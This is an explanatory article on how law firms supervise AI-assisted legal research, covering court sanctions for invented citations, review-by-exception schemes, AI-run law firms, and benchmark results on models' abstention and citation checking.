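The ABA committee addressed remote work before it addressed AI. In Formal Opinion 498 (2021), it said that the Model Rules allow lawyers to practice virtually, meaning outside a traditional office with the help of technology, but that doing so does not reduce their duty to supervise. A supervisor must still ensure that people complete their work competently, securely and on time, which requires regular contact with associates, assistants and paralegals. The committee also recommended routine conversations so that supervisors would notice how their colleagues were coping.

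The London partner must therefore meet the same standard as if the junior lawyer sat next door, but he has to work harder to do so. Fucile describes a notoriously short-tempered partner whom associates used to approach early in the morning and ask, "do you have a minute?" He always said yes and patiently answered their questions. Lawyers in different places can still have such exchanges, but they now take some planning. Research on remote work gives this concern some support.

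Fucile illustrates the danger with *People v. Crabill*, a Colorado disciplinary case from 2023. A partner told a second-year associate to prepare a motion to set aside a judgment for a client who wanted to keep costs down. The associate had never written one and apparently got little guidance. He looked through the firm's files for a template, then used a free chatbot instead of going back to the partner. He filed the motion without checking its citations, which the chatbot had invented. When the judge questioned him, he did not admit this at first. The firm fired him, and he was later suspended from practice.

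Nothing suggests that the partner was working remotely, and Fucile says the failures of training, supervision and trust would have been just as clear whether the two lawyers worked down the hall from each other or across the state. But the associate needed to ask a question and did not feel able to. That is more likely to happen in a firm whose lawyers rarely meet, unless the firm gives juniors an easy way to ask. Fucile advises partners to let juniors see how they handle ethical problems, and juniors not to be afraid to interrupt.

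Under Model Rule 5.2, a junior lawyer remains bound by the ethics rules even when she follows a supervisor's orders. But she is protected if she accepts the supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty. After *Park*, a supervisor's assurance that nobody needs to read the cases cited in a federal brief in New York would be very unlikely to qualify.

### What courts make of a firm's policies

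A written policy can help a firm after a mistake. In *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock* (2025), which Fucile also discusses, a federal court in Oregon ordered an explanation of false AI-generated citations. The firm showed that an associate had not followed its policies and that it had taken remedial steps once it discovered the problem. The court considered both facts in resolving the matter. Judge Kang likewise gave Webb credit for new training and software but still fined him. Some firms tighten their rules only after an embarrassment, as Gordon Rees did with its cite-checking policy after the *Jackson Hospital* bankruptcy.

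The supervisor fared worse in *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C* (2026), decided in January by the Supreme Court in Suffolk County, which is a trial court despite its name. The owners of a collapsed house had sued their architect, whose lawyer filed papers that contained fake cases and quotations and copied large parts of someone else's brief. Justice Linda Kevins found that the supervising lawyer had failed to keep up with the technology in use, and that both the supervisor and the firm had not exercised reasonable oversight. She fined the two lawyers $1,000 each and ordered the firm to pay $8,000 toward the other side's fees and costs.

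Kevins applied the New York version of Rule 5.1, the rule the regulators' case depends on. According to Mondaq's *From Hallucinations To Sanctions*, she held that effective supervision requires substantive review, particularly when junior lawyers and new technology are involved. A firm cannot meet that standard with a policy document alone. But substantive review is less than Kang's minimum, because a partner could examine an argument closely and test its main authorities without checking every citation.

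### A remote review, step by step

Neither the ABA's opinions nor *Mazur* supplies a checklist. For the airline memo, a procedure that met their standards might work as follows.

The junior lawyer in Chicago starts the record with her first question. She saves each prompt and answer, because a small change in wording can change what the software returns. She then opens all nine cases in a research database and fills in a table with one row per citation. In each row she records the sentence in the memo, the passage that supports it, the page number, and whose view the passage expresses. The last entry should expose any quotation taken from the losing side's argument. She also runs every case through a citator and saves the dated report.

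Next she lists the points she could not settle. The main one is whether any court that binds the New York judge has decided that bankruptcy pauses the two-year period. If none has, she notes which other courts have ruled on it and how. The memo's confident prose may hide the fact that these points are unsettled, so the list has to accompany the draft, along with the prompts, the nine opinions, the table and the citator report.

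A colleague who has not seen the memo then researches the same question from scratch to look for cases it missed. If he read the memo first, he might use its search terms and find only the same nine cases.

| Person | What they read | What they confirm in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Junior lawyer, Chicago | All nine cases, plus the software's answers | Each case exists, supports the memo and is still good law |
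| Second researcher, any office | The question, but not the memo | Whether a fresh search finds authority that the memo omits |
| Partner, London | The whole argument, the list of open points and the main cases | Which cases he read, and how the brief should present the open points |
| Signer, New York | The final brief and all nine cases | The Rule 11 certificate |

The partner writes his questions beside the relevant row of the table. When he starts work at nine in London, it is usually three in the morning in Chicago, so he cannot expect an immediate answer. The junior lawyer replies in the same place with a page reference, so the signer can later see both the doubt and how she resolved it. Some questions need a conversation, such as whether to admit that no binding decision exists. A fixed call each afternoon, London time, lets her raise worries she might not put in writing. Afterward,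 one of them adds the decision to the list of open points.

When the partner approves the draft, he identifies the version, the date and the cases he has read. If he read three of the nine cases, he says so. The signer then knows how far to rely on his approval. If anyone later changes a legal proposition, the partner has to approve that passage again, and somebody in New York runs the citator once more on the day of filing.

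The firm keeps all of this in its central filing system, not on one person's laptop, and protects the prompts as carefully as the rest of the file because they may contain the client's secrets. A court may require some of these records. Judge Kang's standing order, which applies to all his civil cases, requires lawyers to identify text they drafted with AI and to keep records of their prompts in case he asks for them. Such records can also settle disputes. Katherine Cervantes blamed a copying error for the false citation in *Hill*. If she had kept CoCounsel's original answer, she could have shown whether the software had invented the citation.

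The procedure would not save much time. In the earlier invented example, the junior lawyer needed five hours with AI, including three to read the nine cases. Suppose the table takes her another half hour, the second search takes an hour, the partner spends an hour on three cases, and the signer spends three hours on all nine. The total is ten and a half hours. If the partner and the signer each read all nine cases and nobody ran a second search, the total would be eleven and a half hours. The procedure would save an hour and replace most of the partner's reading with a search that could find the missing case.

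Whether that is a good exchange depends partly on which three cases the partner reads. He will probably choose them from the junior lawyer's list of open points, which can include only doubts that she or her colleague has noticed or the software has flagged.

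## The view that people should review only what the system flags

The London partner has an hour for the airline memo, enough to read three of its nine cases. If software marked the most doubtful citations, he would have more than his colleagues' suspicions to help him choose which three to read. Some lawyers, researchers and AI-based law firms would go further and have people review only the marked items, letting everything else through. This is known as review by exception.

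Supporters of this view start from the shortage of lawyers' time. Suppose, with invented figures, that the partner's teams produce 200 citations a week and that each takes 20 minutes to check, as in the airline example. Checking them all would take about 67 hours. If the software flagged one in ten and he checked only those, he would need less than seven hours. Supporters expect most of the other 180 to back up familiar points on which mistakes are rare.

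The method also suits a firm with several offices, because flagged items can wait in a shared queue. The junior lawyer in Chicago could send her bankruptcy question to the colleague who knows the subject best, and a reviewer in London could deal with it before the Chicago office opens.

Rafael Patron, an Italian AI specialist, accepts part of this argument. Supervision that re-examines everything "will collapse under its own weight", he wrote in Legal Futures' *AI in law firms* (2026). He would, however, sort AI-assisted tasks by the harm an error could do, not by how uncertain the software's output seems. A supervisor would read a covering letter as she would any junior's draft, and save her closest attention for work such as a research note that decides whether a client sues. He warns that an AI draft tends to read as finished throughout, whereas a junior's note usually shows where its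 writer was unsure.

In *A Supervisory AI Agent Approach to Responsible Use of GenAI* (2024), Megan Ma and John Nay proposed that software should do the flagging. Ma worked at CodeX, Stanford's center for legal technology, and Nay had founded Norm Ai, whose product they cite as an example. They thought that bar associations had explained what responsible use of AI looks like but not how to put it into practice. They based their proposal on the alarm in a self-driving car that prompts an inattentive driver to take the wheel. A second AI program, the "supervisory agent", would monitor the first and alert a lawyer when necessary, providing "signposts that signal precisely when human experts can and should intervene".

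They demonstrated the idea on a chatbot that answers questions about one area of regulation. If one agent judges that a question falls outside that area, it sends the question and the chatbot's answer to a lawyer. Two other agents end the conversation, one if it detects a malicious attack and the other if it is at least moderately confident that the user has entered personal data. Labels on the screen show whether a person or a program wrote each message.

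Ma and Nay gave no figures for how often the agents missed something. Their test for involving a lawyer depends on the subject of the question, not the quality of the answer, so a system that handles precedent needs other triggers. For example, the airline question would be within the scope of a research tool built for aviation law, so no lawyer would see the answer even if the courts had never settled the point.

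### From the answer to the queue

For the airline memo, the process could have four steps. The research system answers the question and attaches an authority to each legal proposition. A second check, which might combine another model with a citator, scores each proposition and records any warning signs. The software then applies a rule the firm set in advance. Propositions that pass go into the draft, and the rest go to a qualified lawyer with the question, the answer, the retrieved passages and the reason for the flag. The lawyer confirms the answer, corrects it or records that the question is open.

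Five triggers would cover most of the problems that software might detect.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The score falls below the firm's threshold | A wrong answer with a high score |
| Two models disagree | A second model reads the case differently or reaches another result | A mistake that both models make |
| Citator warning | A later court has overruled, reversed or criticized the case | A case that is good law but does not support the point |
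| Conflicting courts | The search finds decisions that go both ways | A conflict of which the search found only one side |
| No authority found | The search returns nothing close to the question | An open question that resembles a settled one |

Agreement between models is weaker evidence of correctness than it may appear. All six models in Demir's *Bernal* test picked the same wrong holding, so comparing any two of them would not have flagged the error.

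Triggers can also go off too often. A citator may carry a warning about an old case because a later court criticized a part of it that the memo does not use. If most of the 200 weekly citations carried such warnings, the partner would have to read nearly everything again or start dismissing the flags unread.

### Where to set the threshold

The confidence trigger needs a numerical threshold, which the firm can work out by comparing the cost of a review with the cost of a mistake.

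Let one review cost 1 unit, and let a wrong citation that gets through cost k units. Let p be the probability that the system's citation is right. If a lawyer reviews the citation, the firm pays 1. If nobody does, the firm pays k with probability 1 − p, which comes to (1 − p) × k on average. Review is therefore worthwhile when

(1 − p) × k > 1.

Dividing both sides by k gives 1 − p > 1/k, which is the same as

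p < 1 − 1/k.

If a wrong citation costs five times as much as a review, the firm should review any citation with less than an 80 percent chance of being right. If it costs ten times as much, the threshold rises to 90 percent. Leaving a citation with an 85 percent chance unreviewed would then cost, on average, 1.5 times as much as reviewing it, so a lawyer should look at it. Leaving one with a 95 percent chance unreviewed would cost only half as much as a review, so the firm should let it through.

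For court papers, k is probably much higher than ten. If a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour, a 20-minute check costs $100. A loss of $10,000, the fine in *Noland*, would make k 100 and the threshold 99 percent. The average cost is lower because courts do not notice or punish every bad citation. But the fine leaves out the harm to the client and the risk of a disciplinary case, either of which could cost far more.

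On these figures, the rule comes close to the strict view for briefs, because few citations would score above 99 percent unless the system was extremely accurate and its scores reflected that. But if an error in a routine reminder letter would cost no more than the check, k is at most 1 and the formula never calls for a review.

However, a lawyer can't simply trade off a duty to a court against other considerations. Under *Park v. Kim*, the New York signer must read the nine cases even if the system gives each a 99.9 percent chance of being right. The English regulator is more receptive to sorting by risk. The SRA's August warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), calls "a proportionate, risk-based approach" essential. But it also tells solicitors to be assured that every named case they put before a court is genuine, relevant and verifiable, and says that relying on an AI output would not be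 a suitable defense.

The formula also depends on two assumptions. One is that p is calibrated, meaning that about 95 percent of the citations scored at 95 percent are right. If only 80 percent of them are right and k is ten, the firm would let them all through and lose an average of two units on each citation, when reviewing it would have taken one.

The other assumption is that the review finds the right answer. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, a review prevents only half of the expected loss, and the threshold for k = 10 falls from 90 to 80 percent. Less accurate reviewers are therefore sent fewer items. A firm in that position should probably improve its reviews before it lowers its threshold. An open question may also have no right answer, in which case the reviewer can only establish that the point is unsettled and decide how the brief should present it.

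### Garfield.Law

Garfield.Law, the first AI-based law firm the SRA authorized, relies less on review by exception than its publicity might suggest. Philip Young, a former City of London litigator, founded it with Daniel Long, a quantum physicist. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court in England and Wales.

A user uploads an unpaid invoice, and Garfield checks whether the claim is still in time and whether the debtor appears solvent. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* gave the 2025 prices as £2 for a polite reminder and £7.50 for a formal letter before action. If the debtor does not pay, Garfield can prepare the claim, respond to a defense, and put together the documents and written argument for trial. A rule-based program controls the process, and a language model works within it.

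When the SRA announced Garfield's authorization in May 2025, it confirmed that the system would not be able to propose case law, which the SRA considered a high-risk area for language models. The client has to approve every step, and named solicitors remain responsible for all of the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong. Because Garfield does not propose case law, it avoids the hardest part of the airline memo, and its record cannot show whether software can safely decide which questions of precedent need a lawyer.

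A client such as a plumber chasing an invoice can confirm the facts but not the law, so the client's approval is not legal review. That review fell to Young. The American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law* identifies him as the firm's named solicitor and the reviewer of all its outputs. In May 2025 he was checking every document himself, which the Law Gazette noted would not be viable if the system became widely used. Young told Legal Futures that he would move to a "risk-based sampling approach" once he was confident in the results.

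Young argued that the High Court's 2025 ruling in *Mazur* did not affect Garfield, because software is not a "person" under the Legal Services Act. He also pointed out that a solicitor still checked each document before it went out. According to Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*, he said he would recruit more solicitors if the volume became too much for him, and would add automated checks to the human ones.

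Young said that defended claims took the most checking time, though official statistics showed that only about 2 to 5 percent of cases were defended. This fits the argument that a few hard items need most of a lawyer's attention. But small debt claims are far more alike than the matters an ordinary law firm handles.

By April 2026 Young was describing the checks slightly differently. He told Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, that before documents were issued, a lawyer checked those that language models had helped create. This may exclude documents that the rule-based program produces alone, or he may have worded it more loosely. He added that lawyers rarely changed anything Garfield had done, and that a human in the loop "might be more a risk factor than a benefit".

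A low correction rate is ambiguous evidence for that claim, because the documents may be good or the reviewer may have stopped noticing errors. To tell which, somebody would have to plant known errors in the documents or have a second lawyer check them independently.

Garfield won its first trial on 14 May 2026, at Wandsworth County Court. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant, recovered £7,000 in unpaid fees and defeated a counterclaim. She paid Garfield about £400. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* reported that the system prepared her case and that the firm hired a barrister shortly before the hearing.

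Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins in UK first* (2026) reported that no lawyer had handled the work before trial. That is hard to reconcile with what Young had said in April, unless the writer did not count checking documents as handling them. Garfield said it had by then recovered around £500,000 and processed more than 600 claims. That is about a dozen claims a week over roughly a year, so volume alone had probably not yet forced the firm to stop checking everything.

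The SRA's rules have also become more specific since it authorized Garfield. Legal Futures reports that the SRA's June 2026 guidance allows firms to use AI tools to support supervision, but an authorized person must remain accountable for both the process and the work. RPC's *Lawyers Covered* (2026) explains that firms must also be able to show what arrangements they chose and their risk-based reasons. A firm that reviewed only citations scoring below 90 percent would therefore need to explain why it chose that threshold.

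### LawFairy

LawFairy, an immigration firm that the SRA authorized in February 2026, comes closer to review by exception. Its software follows rules that people wrote in advance, so the same facts always produce the same result. Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA* does not count this as AI, though Thomas does. The firm told the Law Gazette that it uses generative AI only for the interface. In a press release, LawFairy (2026) gave as its reason that many AI tools produce answers that vary or that the tools cannot explain, while regulated legal services need outcomes that are "correct, accountable and capable of explanation".

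Sebastian Jenks, the firm's head of commercial, told Thomas that a large proportion of immigration cases depend on objective criteria. The software assesses these criteria. Other cases require judgment on questions such as whether an applicant is credible, whether a refusal would interfere disproportionately with family life, or whether someone needs protection from persecution. The system organizes the evidence in these cases and flags them for human input. Users can also bring in a regulated adviser at any stage with one click. Jenks described the aim as "to support, rather than replace, human judgement where it is evaluative".

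LawFairy sorts cases by type, so it does not need a calibrated confidence score. But its designers have to foresee which facts call for judgment. Sönke Lund, who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, told Thomas that such a system might not detect when a case falls under an exception or a discretion that its rules leave out. The software would then treat a case that needed a lawyer as routine.

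### Errors that set off no flag

Lund's concern applies to any system that selects which work people review. If the software fails to detect an error, no reviewer sees it. Legal Futures reported that the SRA gave a similar warning in an older report on AI, telling solicitors not to trust the technology to "judge its own accuracy".

Suppose the airline memo treats the Montreal Convention question as settled by a real case, but that case is about how bankruptcy affects a different deadline. The system reports 97 percent confidence, and a second model gives the same result from the same passage. The citator shows no criticism, because the case is good law on its own subject. The search finds no conflicting decision, and it doesn't report a lack of authority because it did find a case. None of the five triggers goes off, even though the memo presents an open question as settled.

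The missing tenth case is even harder to catch. Only citations in the memo get confidence scores, so an omitted case can't be flagged for falling below the threshold.

Documents can lack detail as well as contain errors. In 2025, a Channel 4 documentary asked Garfield and a trainee solicitor to prepare the same £4,500 claim for a builder. The trainee took four hours and Garfield less than ten minutes. The trainee's supervisor compared the documents without knowing which were the trainee's. She chose the trainee's because they contained more information, and said a judge would have to ask "quite a few questions" about Garfield's. The test involved only one claim and one assessor, but a check limited to the contents of a document would miss omissions like these.

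Review by exception can also make its own failures hard to detect. If people check only flagged work, they find errors only there, and a firm could take the lack of known errors in unflagged work as proof that its flagging threshold is right.

Supporters answer that the firm can also check a random sample of the unflagged work. The SRA already expects something similar when lawyers supervise people. Before the June 2026 revision, *Effective supervision* said a supervisor who relies on a sample should include work the junior has not asked her to look at. The same reasoning applies to software, which is no more likely than a junior to flag a mistake it has not detected.

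A random sample lets the firm test the system's scores. If reviewers check 200 unflagged citations that the system scored at about 95 percent and find 30 wrong, the true figure is nearer 85 percent. With k at ten, the firm should start sending such citations to a lawyer and recheck similar work it has already let through. Reviewers have to research each question afresh, because reading only the cited case would not reveal a case the system missed.

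Random sampling is better for estimating how many errors the system missed than for catching them. Suppose a firm produces 1,000 citations a month and its system flags 100. If 2 percent of the other 900 are wrong, 18 bad citations went unflagged. A reviewer who checked 90 of the 900 at random would find about two of them on average and miss the other 16. In about one month in seven, the reviewer would find none.

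Sixteen faults a month might be tolerable in reminder letters but not in court filings. The SRA made a similar distinction in its older guidance, which allowed supervisors to check a small sample of standardized, low-risk work. In one example, a firm's junior staff handled a large volume of legal aid cases in which mistakes could seriously harm clients. The firm thought it unrealistic to look at every file, so its supervisors checked a small sample. The SRA said it would not consider that effective supervision and that the firm should pay for enough supervisors to match the risk. On that reasoning, the shortage of lawyers' time that motivates review by exception does not justify light checks on high-risk work.

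Sampling is particularly weak on open questions of precedent. If one citation in twenty concerned an open question, the monthly check of 90 citations would include only four or five of this kind, far too few to show whether the firm could rely on the system's scores for them. The firm could sample open questions more heavily, but a person or a program would first have to recognize them as open.

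## Can an AI system tell that a precedent question is open?

Review by exception protects a client from a mistake about an open question only if the software detects that the question is open. For the airline memo, a useful system would report that it had found no binding decision on whether bankruptcy pauses the two-year period, instead of offering the closest case it had. Researchers call it abstention when a system declines to answer or reports that no listed authority applies.

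Early chatbots almost never declined to answer. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Matthew Dahl and colleagues asked four models whether particular federal cases existed and recorded an abstention rate of zero for each model.

Telling a model that it may decline to answer can make it too cautious. In *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain* (2024), such an instruction led SaulLM, a model built for legal work, to decline 86 percent of the questions. On the most lenient scoring, the share of its answers that were right rose from 61 to 68 percent, but it answered only 10 percent of all the questions correctly. When the prompt also included a few worked examples, SaulLM declined 40 percent of the questions and answered 81 percent of the rest correctly.

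The Stanford study, which first appeared in 2024, found errors on 17 to 33 percent of queries to commercial research tools, some of which their makers had marketed as free of hallucinations. Demir gives a rate of at least 58 percent for general-purpose models of that period. Both figures are now mainly of historical interest, and an overall error rate does not show how often the tools failed on open questions.

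### What models do when the right answer is missing

Demir's October 2026 experiment, the source of the *In re Bernal* example, measured abstention directly. He used all 5,314 test items from CaseHOLD, a public collection of passages from American court opinions. As in *Bernal*, the models had to pick the missing holding from five candidates or choose "none of these".

He replaced the correct holding with a similar one in 1,670 randomly chosen items, so "none of these" was the right answer to those. He left the correct holding in the other 3,644 items, so a model that chose "none of these" for one of them abstained needlessly.

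He gave the items to six models that generate text and four "decision models", which are also built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. The company TypeSafe released the first decision model, Jev, in September 2026. The results for six of the ten models show the range.

| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when the right one was there |
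|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generates text | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generates text | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generates text | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Jev | Decision model | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision model | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision model | 56.5% | 1.8% |

Gemini and GPT-4o-mini were at the two ends of the range for models that generate text. Even the best of these models picked a wrong holding in 38 percent of the items that had no right one. Jev did so in 30 percent, but it also abstained on 26 percent of the items that did have a right answer. A lawyer would have to look up each of those answers, which the system could have supplied.

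Whether Jev's caution is useful depends on how common open questions are. Demir removed the right holding from 31 percent of the items, probably a far higher share than a law firm would encounter. If only 50 citations in 1,000 lacked a right answer, then at the rates in the table Jev would flag 35 of them and 249 of the other 950, so only about one in eight of its flags would be justified. Gemini would flag 31 of the 50 and 40 of the others. More than four in ten of its flags would be justified, so a reviewer would probably take them more seriously.

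Demir mostly tested his vendors' smaller, cheaper models, and he set those that generate text to their lowest reasoning setting or close to it. Larger models given more time might do better, but more reasoning does not reliably help. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues in which training models to reason improved their scores on reasoning tests but made them an average of 24 percent worse at abstaining.

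### Whether the confidence scores can be trusted

A firm that reviews only low-confidence answers needs confidence scores that fall when the right authority is missing. In a pilot on 1,000 items, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna, a text-generating model, to state its confidence. It picked a holding in 60 percent of the items that had no right one, and its stated confidence in those picks averaged 91 percent. Across the whole pilot, its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, compared with 7 or 8 for two decision models.

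Confidence scores like GPT-6 Luna's are still somewhat useful. When Demir treated every answer below 90 percent confidence as an abstention, wrong picks fell to about the same level as when he let a decision model veto doubtful answers. But a firm can find a suitable threshold only by testing the model on questions whose answers the firm already knows.

Decision models make the threshold easier to adjust because they give "none of these" its own probability. In pairs of items where only one had a right holding, the four decision models gave "none" a higher probability for the other item 73 to 89 percent of the time. However, none of them beat Gemini at the same level of caution. When Demir set pplx-decider to abstain needlessly as often as Gemini, it recognized 58 percent of the items without a right holding, compared with Gemini's 62 percent.

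Decision models may also suit firms that cannot send client material to an outside service. Demir trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to reproduce Jev's probabilities, which took about 90 minutes on one workstation. The trained model picked a holding in 31 percent of the items where none was correct, almost the same rate as Jev. Like Jev, it also abstained too often.

### One model or two

Demir next tested whether a second model, pplx-decider, could catch Gemini's mistakes. He accepted Gemini's answer only when both models chose the same option, and sent every other item to a person. He reported results for 3,720 items, having used the rest to tune other ways of combining models.

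On its own, Gemini gave a wrong citation on 18.4 percent of the items and needlessly flagged 3.0 percent for review. With the second model, wrong citations fell to 9.4 percent and needless reviews rose to 12.7 percent. The table shows what these rates mean for 1,000 items, where one wrong citation counts as much as k needless reviews.

| Per 1,000 items | Gemini alone | Gemini and pplx-decider must agree |
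|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations | 184 | 94 |
| Needless reviews | 30 | 127 |
| Total cost at k = 1 | 214 | 221 |
| Total cost at k = 5 | 950 | 597 |
| Total cost at k = 10 | 1,870 | 1,067 |

At k = 5, for example, Gemini alone has a total cost of 5 × 184 + 30 = 950. Adding the second model avoids 90 wrong citations but causes 97 more needless reviews, so it lowers the total cost if a wrong citation costs more than 97/90, or about 1.08, times as much as a review. Almost any lawyer would put that ratio above 1.08.

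But these totals understate the reviewer's work, because Demir counted an item as correct when the system rightly flagged that no holding applied, even though a person still has to research it. About 314 of every 1,000 items had no applicable holding. Gemini flags 62 percent of these, or about 195, and adding them to the 30 already counted brings its review queue to roughly 225 items.

With two models, the queue is even longer. At most 94 of the 314 items got through as wrong citations, so the system must have flagged at least 220. Adding the 127 needless reviews gives a queue of between 347 and 441. If each review costs one unit, the second model reduces the total cost only when k is above a threshold between 1.4 and 2.4. At k = 5, the total is 817 to 911 units with the second model and 1,145 without it. The true cost of review is probably higher, because researching an open question takes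 much longer than looking up a case.

The agreement rule still lets through 94 wrong citations in 1,000. On items as hard as these, a memo with nine citations would contain nearly one wrong citation on average. Demir found that at k = 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the items to a person, which cut wrong citations to about 2 percent or less.

The choice of second model matters too. None of the six text-generating models would have caught the *Bernal* error, but three of the four decision models correctly chose "none of these".

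### Checking what a case says

Software could catch a misdescribed case by comparing the memo's claim with the full opinion. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested seven models on this task with 3,396 claims about recent decisions of New York's highest court. The opinions supported about a quarter of the claims, contradicted about half, and neither supported nor contradicted the rest.

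The models wrongly accepted 15.4 percent of the claims that the opinion did not address, but only 4.3 percent of those it contradicted. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, accepted 3.7 percent of the unaddressed claims, while the weakest, Llama 3.3, accepted 49 percent. Gemini may have had an advantage, because the researchers used it to extract examples from real briefs and apparently also to write the claims.

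Some mistakes came from what the models had learned in training. One opinion mentioned only the section number of a traffic law, and the claim described the offense as leaving the scene of an accident. Most of the models marked the claim as supported. Many lawyers would accept that description too, but filling gaps with outside knowledge is dangerous on the airline question, because a model that has learned that bankruptcy often pauses deadlines might read that rule into a case about something else.

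The models also had some trouble telling a majority opinion from a dissent. When a claim attributed the majority's view to a dissenting judge, or the reverse, they caught the error 86 percent of the time on average, and two of them caught it only 77 percent of the time. A lawyer who relied on such a check could cite a dissenting view as the law.

Only eight of the 3,396 claims produced wrong answers from all seven models, while 290 produced wrong answers from at least three. This supports using a second model, though the test gave each model the right opinion, which in practice somebody has to find first.

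### Searching for false citations

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave models that harder job. They took 1,000 excerpts from American appeal briefs filed before 2022 and inserted errors into half of them: invented cases, wrong case names, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated holdings. They added 300 descriptions of holdings that older models had written, most of them wrong. The models could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions.

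No system found nearly all of the errors without raising many false alarms. GPT-5 found 84 percent of the false passages, but only 41 percent of the passages it flagged were false. For every 100 errors, it would catch 84 and raise about 120 false alarms. Claude Code, a commercial system running Opus 4.8, would catch 63 and raise about 20. False alarms would probably be a larger share of the flags in ordinary work, because most briefs contain fewer errors than these excerpts did.

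GPT-5 found 95 percent of the altered quotations and 83 percent of the misstated holdings, but only 53 percent of the wrong page numbers. Free databases often lack the official page numbers, so a better model would not necessarily solve that problem.

Gaps in the database also caused false alarms. The test included 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener lookup did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66 percent of them, and GPT-5 flagged 25 percent. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the rest from other sources and left 33 unresolved. A lawyer whose search finds nothing faces the same difficulty. CourtListener also does not show whether a case is still good law.

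Long documents make the task harder. GPT-5 used an average of 15 steps per excerpt and reached the 30-step limit on nearly a third of the excerpts, sometimes because it repeated searches that had already failed. Most excerpts contained only a few citations, while the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected contained more than 1,000.

Better models may not remove the need for this checking. Liu and colleagues also gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight successive versions of ChatGPT. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from about 25 percent with early models to 1.2 percent with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6 percent with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Charlotin attributes the fall in court cases during 2026 mainly to better models and tools. That explanation may hold for the newest versions, but the earlier improvement did not last.

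### Overruled cases

A memo can accurately describe a real case that is no longer law. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested whether models could recognize this in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* They collected 236 examples in which the U.S. Supreme Court had explicitly overruled one or more of its earlier decisions, and gave five models the full text of each overruling opinion. The median length of these opinions was about 17,600 words.

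The researchers put three questions to each model:

- Which case or cases did this decision overrule?
- Did this decision overrule the named earlier case? The right answer was always yes.
- Did the earlier case overrule this later one? The right answer was always no, because a court cannot overrule a decision it has not yet made.

| Model | Named the overruled cases | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reversed claim |
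|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3 | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |

The models sometimes gave only part of the answer. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two earlier decisions on evidence about the victims of crime, but one response listed only the second. A lawyer who relied on that response might have cited the first as good law. In a different kind of error, a model said that a 1914 decision had overruled a 1925 case.

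GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in different ways when asked to confirm an overruling. GPT-5 wrongly denied it in 55 of the 236 examples and answered "unknown" in only three. Gemini answered "unknown" in 131 and wrongly denied the overruling in only five. A lawyer who gets an "unknown" knows she has to check, but a wrong denial can lead her to believe that an overruled case is still good law.

Under the same cost rule, GPT-5's errors total 55k + 3 units and Gemini's total 5k + 131. GPT-5 has the lower total when a wrong denial counts the same as a review (k = 1), at 58 units compared with 136. But Gemini has the lower total once k exceeds 2.56, and at k = 10 its errors total 181 units, compared with 553 for GPT-5. Gemini would therefore be safer to use for a court filing, despite its much lower accuracy.

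GPT-5 did much worse on older decisions. It named the overruled cases correctly in 82 percent of the examples from 1954 onward, 54 percent of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35 percent of those before 1882. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores fell less, from 75 to 72 to 65 percent. The oldest group contained only 17 examples, so its figures are rough. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older legal language and a shortage of older opinions in the training data explain the decline.

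All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The test was easier than a lawyer's task in one respect, because the researchers supplied the overruling decision. A lawyer usually starts with the old case and uses a citator to find out what happened to it.

The test provides little evidence about false alarms because Zhang and colleagues did not include cases that the later opinion discussed but left standing. A program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 percent on the question that asked it to confirm an overruling, and a program could have rejected every reversed claim by comparing the dates. A yes-or-no answer also cannot show which related rulings survive an overruling, as those based on *Chevron* did.

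### Weakened cases and conflicting courts

Courts more often criticize, limit or decline to follow a decision than overrule it. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2025) tested whether models could distinguish these treatments. The test used 239 examples from a 2018 study by Paul Hellyer, who checked how accurately three commercial citators labeled later decisions and found many errors and inconsistencies. The citators that lawyers rely on are therefore not a perfect standard either.

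Gemini 2.5 Flash did best when the models had to choose among five broad categories, with 79.1 percent correct, but a program that always chose the most common category would have scored 65 percent. That category covered the 156 of 239 examples in which the later court had limited or distinguished the earlier case, finding that it did not apply to the new facts. With more than a dozen detailed labels to choose from, the best model, GPT-5-mini, got 67.7 percent right.

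The scores for each category show where a lawyer would be at risk:

| What the later court did | Examples | Share Gemini found | Share of Gemini's labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overruled or reversed the case, or recognized that it was no longer law | 30 | 70% | 84% |
| Criticized or questioned it | 49 | 55% | 79% |
| Noted a conflict between authorities | 16 | 75% | 35% |

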